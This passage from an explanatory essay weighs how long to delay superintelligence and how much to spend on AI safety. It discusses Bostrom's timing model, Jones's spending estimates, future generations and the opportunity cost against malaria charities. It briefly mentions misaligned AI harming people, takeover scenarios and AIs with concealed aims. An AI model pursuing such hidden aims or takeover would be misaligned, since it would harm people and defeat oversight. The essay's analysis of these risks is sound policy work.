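In the third row, the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so waiting a year removes about two percentage points of risk. But one person in forty dies during that year, and 80% of them would have survived an immediate launch, so about 2% of people die because of the wait. The two effects nearly balance, so the best wait is only eight months.

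Small changes in values can reverse some of these answers. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the answer for a 50% risk that never falls changes from "launch now" to "never". Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a finished system to study, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. A badly designed pause could drive research underground or into the military, or leave behind a worldwide system of control.

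Critics of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly reject its starting point. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent", although at 58 he is older than most people and so, on Bostrom's account, among those who should want an earlier launch. Readers on LessWrong objected that a misaligned AI, or a tyrant with an aligned one, could do worse things to people than kill them. Another reader asked why the paper gave so little attention to ordinary longevity research, which might save many of the same people without the risk from superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in that research would justify a longer wait.

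His model is an argument against long delays but not against safety spending. If more money made the same 20% risk fall by half each year instead of by a tenth, the best wait would lengthen from eight months to 2.6 years, and the risk at launch would drop from about 19% to 3%. An average person's chance of living to see a successful launch would rise from 80% to 91%, even counting deaths during the longer wait. So someone who cares only about people alive today and wants to avoid delay still has a strong reason to fund research that makes the wait shorter or safer.

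### If future generations count

Governments rarely count people who might never be born. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists this among the reasons not to expect humanity to avoid extinction by default. Jones also leaves future people out of his main case, to show that large budgets don't depend on them. When he adds as many future people as there are people today, and values each future life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, the stakes triple, and the simple sum rises from $100,000 to $300,000 a person. The level of spending he finds best rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. It doesn't triple because each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before.

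Counting future generations has a much larger effect on the case against delay. If 170,000 people die today while the world waits, that is a terrible loss to them, but it barely changes how many people will ever live. The prospects of future generations depend on whether humanity survives, so waiting harms them only if something else, such as a nuclear war, ends civilisation in the meantime. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1% a year, an invented figure, and the risk from AI again starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting is worthwhile until another year would lower the AI risk by no more than 0.1 percentage points, which happens when that risk reaches about 1%. That takes 29 years instead of eight months.

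*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) used the same kind of trade-off. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that selfish people should accept even more risk, so a developer that values its own staff's survival might launch earlier than everyone's descendants would want. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be justified if they made the future safer, and he says the narrower view in his 2026 paper is not his whole position.

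In the LessWrong discussion, he defended it as closer to how governments behave, since they spend far more on present citizens than on things like nuclear waste, and leave their debts to the next generation. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic's argument is stronger. Most voters would not give distant descendants equal weight, but if the future could hold very many people with lives worth living, giving each of them even a little weight would favour a longer wait.

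### Small chances and unmeasured effects

Very large futures create a problem of their own. Suppose the future could hold 10¹⁶ people, and a stranger says that your savings would raise the chance of saving them by one in a trillion. The expected gain is

10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹² = 10,000 lives

so simple multiplication tells you to hand over the money, and to do the same for the next stranger with a wilder story. Many philosophers conclude that tiny probabilities of vast gains should not dominate decisions.

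This is a good reason to distrust arguments that depend on trillions of future people, but a weaker objection to Jones's calculation, which doesn't depend on them. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's long debate put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%. If that were entirely a risk of death, removing it would be worth $12,000 per person. A single donor has a tiny effect on the risk, as a single voter does on an election, but a group can sensibly do together what none of its members could achieve alone. People who think the probability is unknowable, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, have a stronger objection, because the calculation then has no agreed starting number.

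The other unknown is how much risk each dollar removes. Jones had no data on this, so he tried values from almost no effect to nearly complete success. Researchers can test whether training makes a model more honest, but they can't measure how much a grant changes the chance of extinction. They can still calculate how effective the work would have to be to justify its cost. Half a billion dollars a year for ten years is about $15 for each American. At a value of $10 million per life, the spending is justified if it lowers each American's risk of death by at least 1.5 in a million.

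That bar is low enough for a sceptic to think safety work might clear it, but no study could confirm that it does. Safety research could also do harm if it speeds up AI. And a low bar for the first half billion dollars does not justify spending 1% of American GDP, about $290 billion a year. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes one well-funded safety organisation. Spending $290 billion would take nearly 10,000 like it, and the whole field had 1,100 people in 2025. For now, the need to train good researchers probably limits the field more than the value assigned to a life does.

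### What other causes would lose

A project can be worth more than it costs and still be a poor use of money if something else would do more good. Some malaria charities can save a life for roughly $5,000, far less than the $10 million that American agencies would pay. At that price, the $5 billion that donors would spend on AI safety over ten years could save a million people. To match this among the world's eight billion people, safety work would have to lower the chance of extinction by

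1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0125%

This is about 85 times the reduction that Jones's method requires for the same money. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% needs safety work to remove only 1/800 of that risk. Someone who accepts the sceptics' 0.12% needs it to remove about a tenth, which is a lot to expect from a small field. Counting future generations would make the required reduction smaller still.

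How much other causes lose also depends on where the money comes from. A foundation that moves a grant from malaria to AI safety buys fewer bed nets for children. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research, because AI companies put everyone at risk and do not bear all of the harm. Most of the money from such a tax would come from AI development. The tax would also slow AI a little, which MIRI would welcome and Bostrom would consider a drawback.

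Some critics think AI safety needs little dedicated funding. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out their reasoning as a formal argument. It holds that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty, which there are already good reasons to reduce, and that people can therefore reduce the risk without devoting much to scenarios of superintelligence and takeover. The paper identifies the last step as the most debatable. That step is also the weakest, because a good reason to do something doesn't guarantee that anyone pays for it, as the poor state of hospitals' cyber defences shows. Better defences also wouldn't replace some work that only a concern about takeover would prompt, such as testing AIs for concealed aims.
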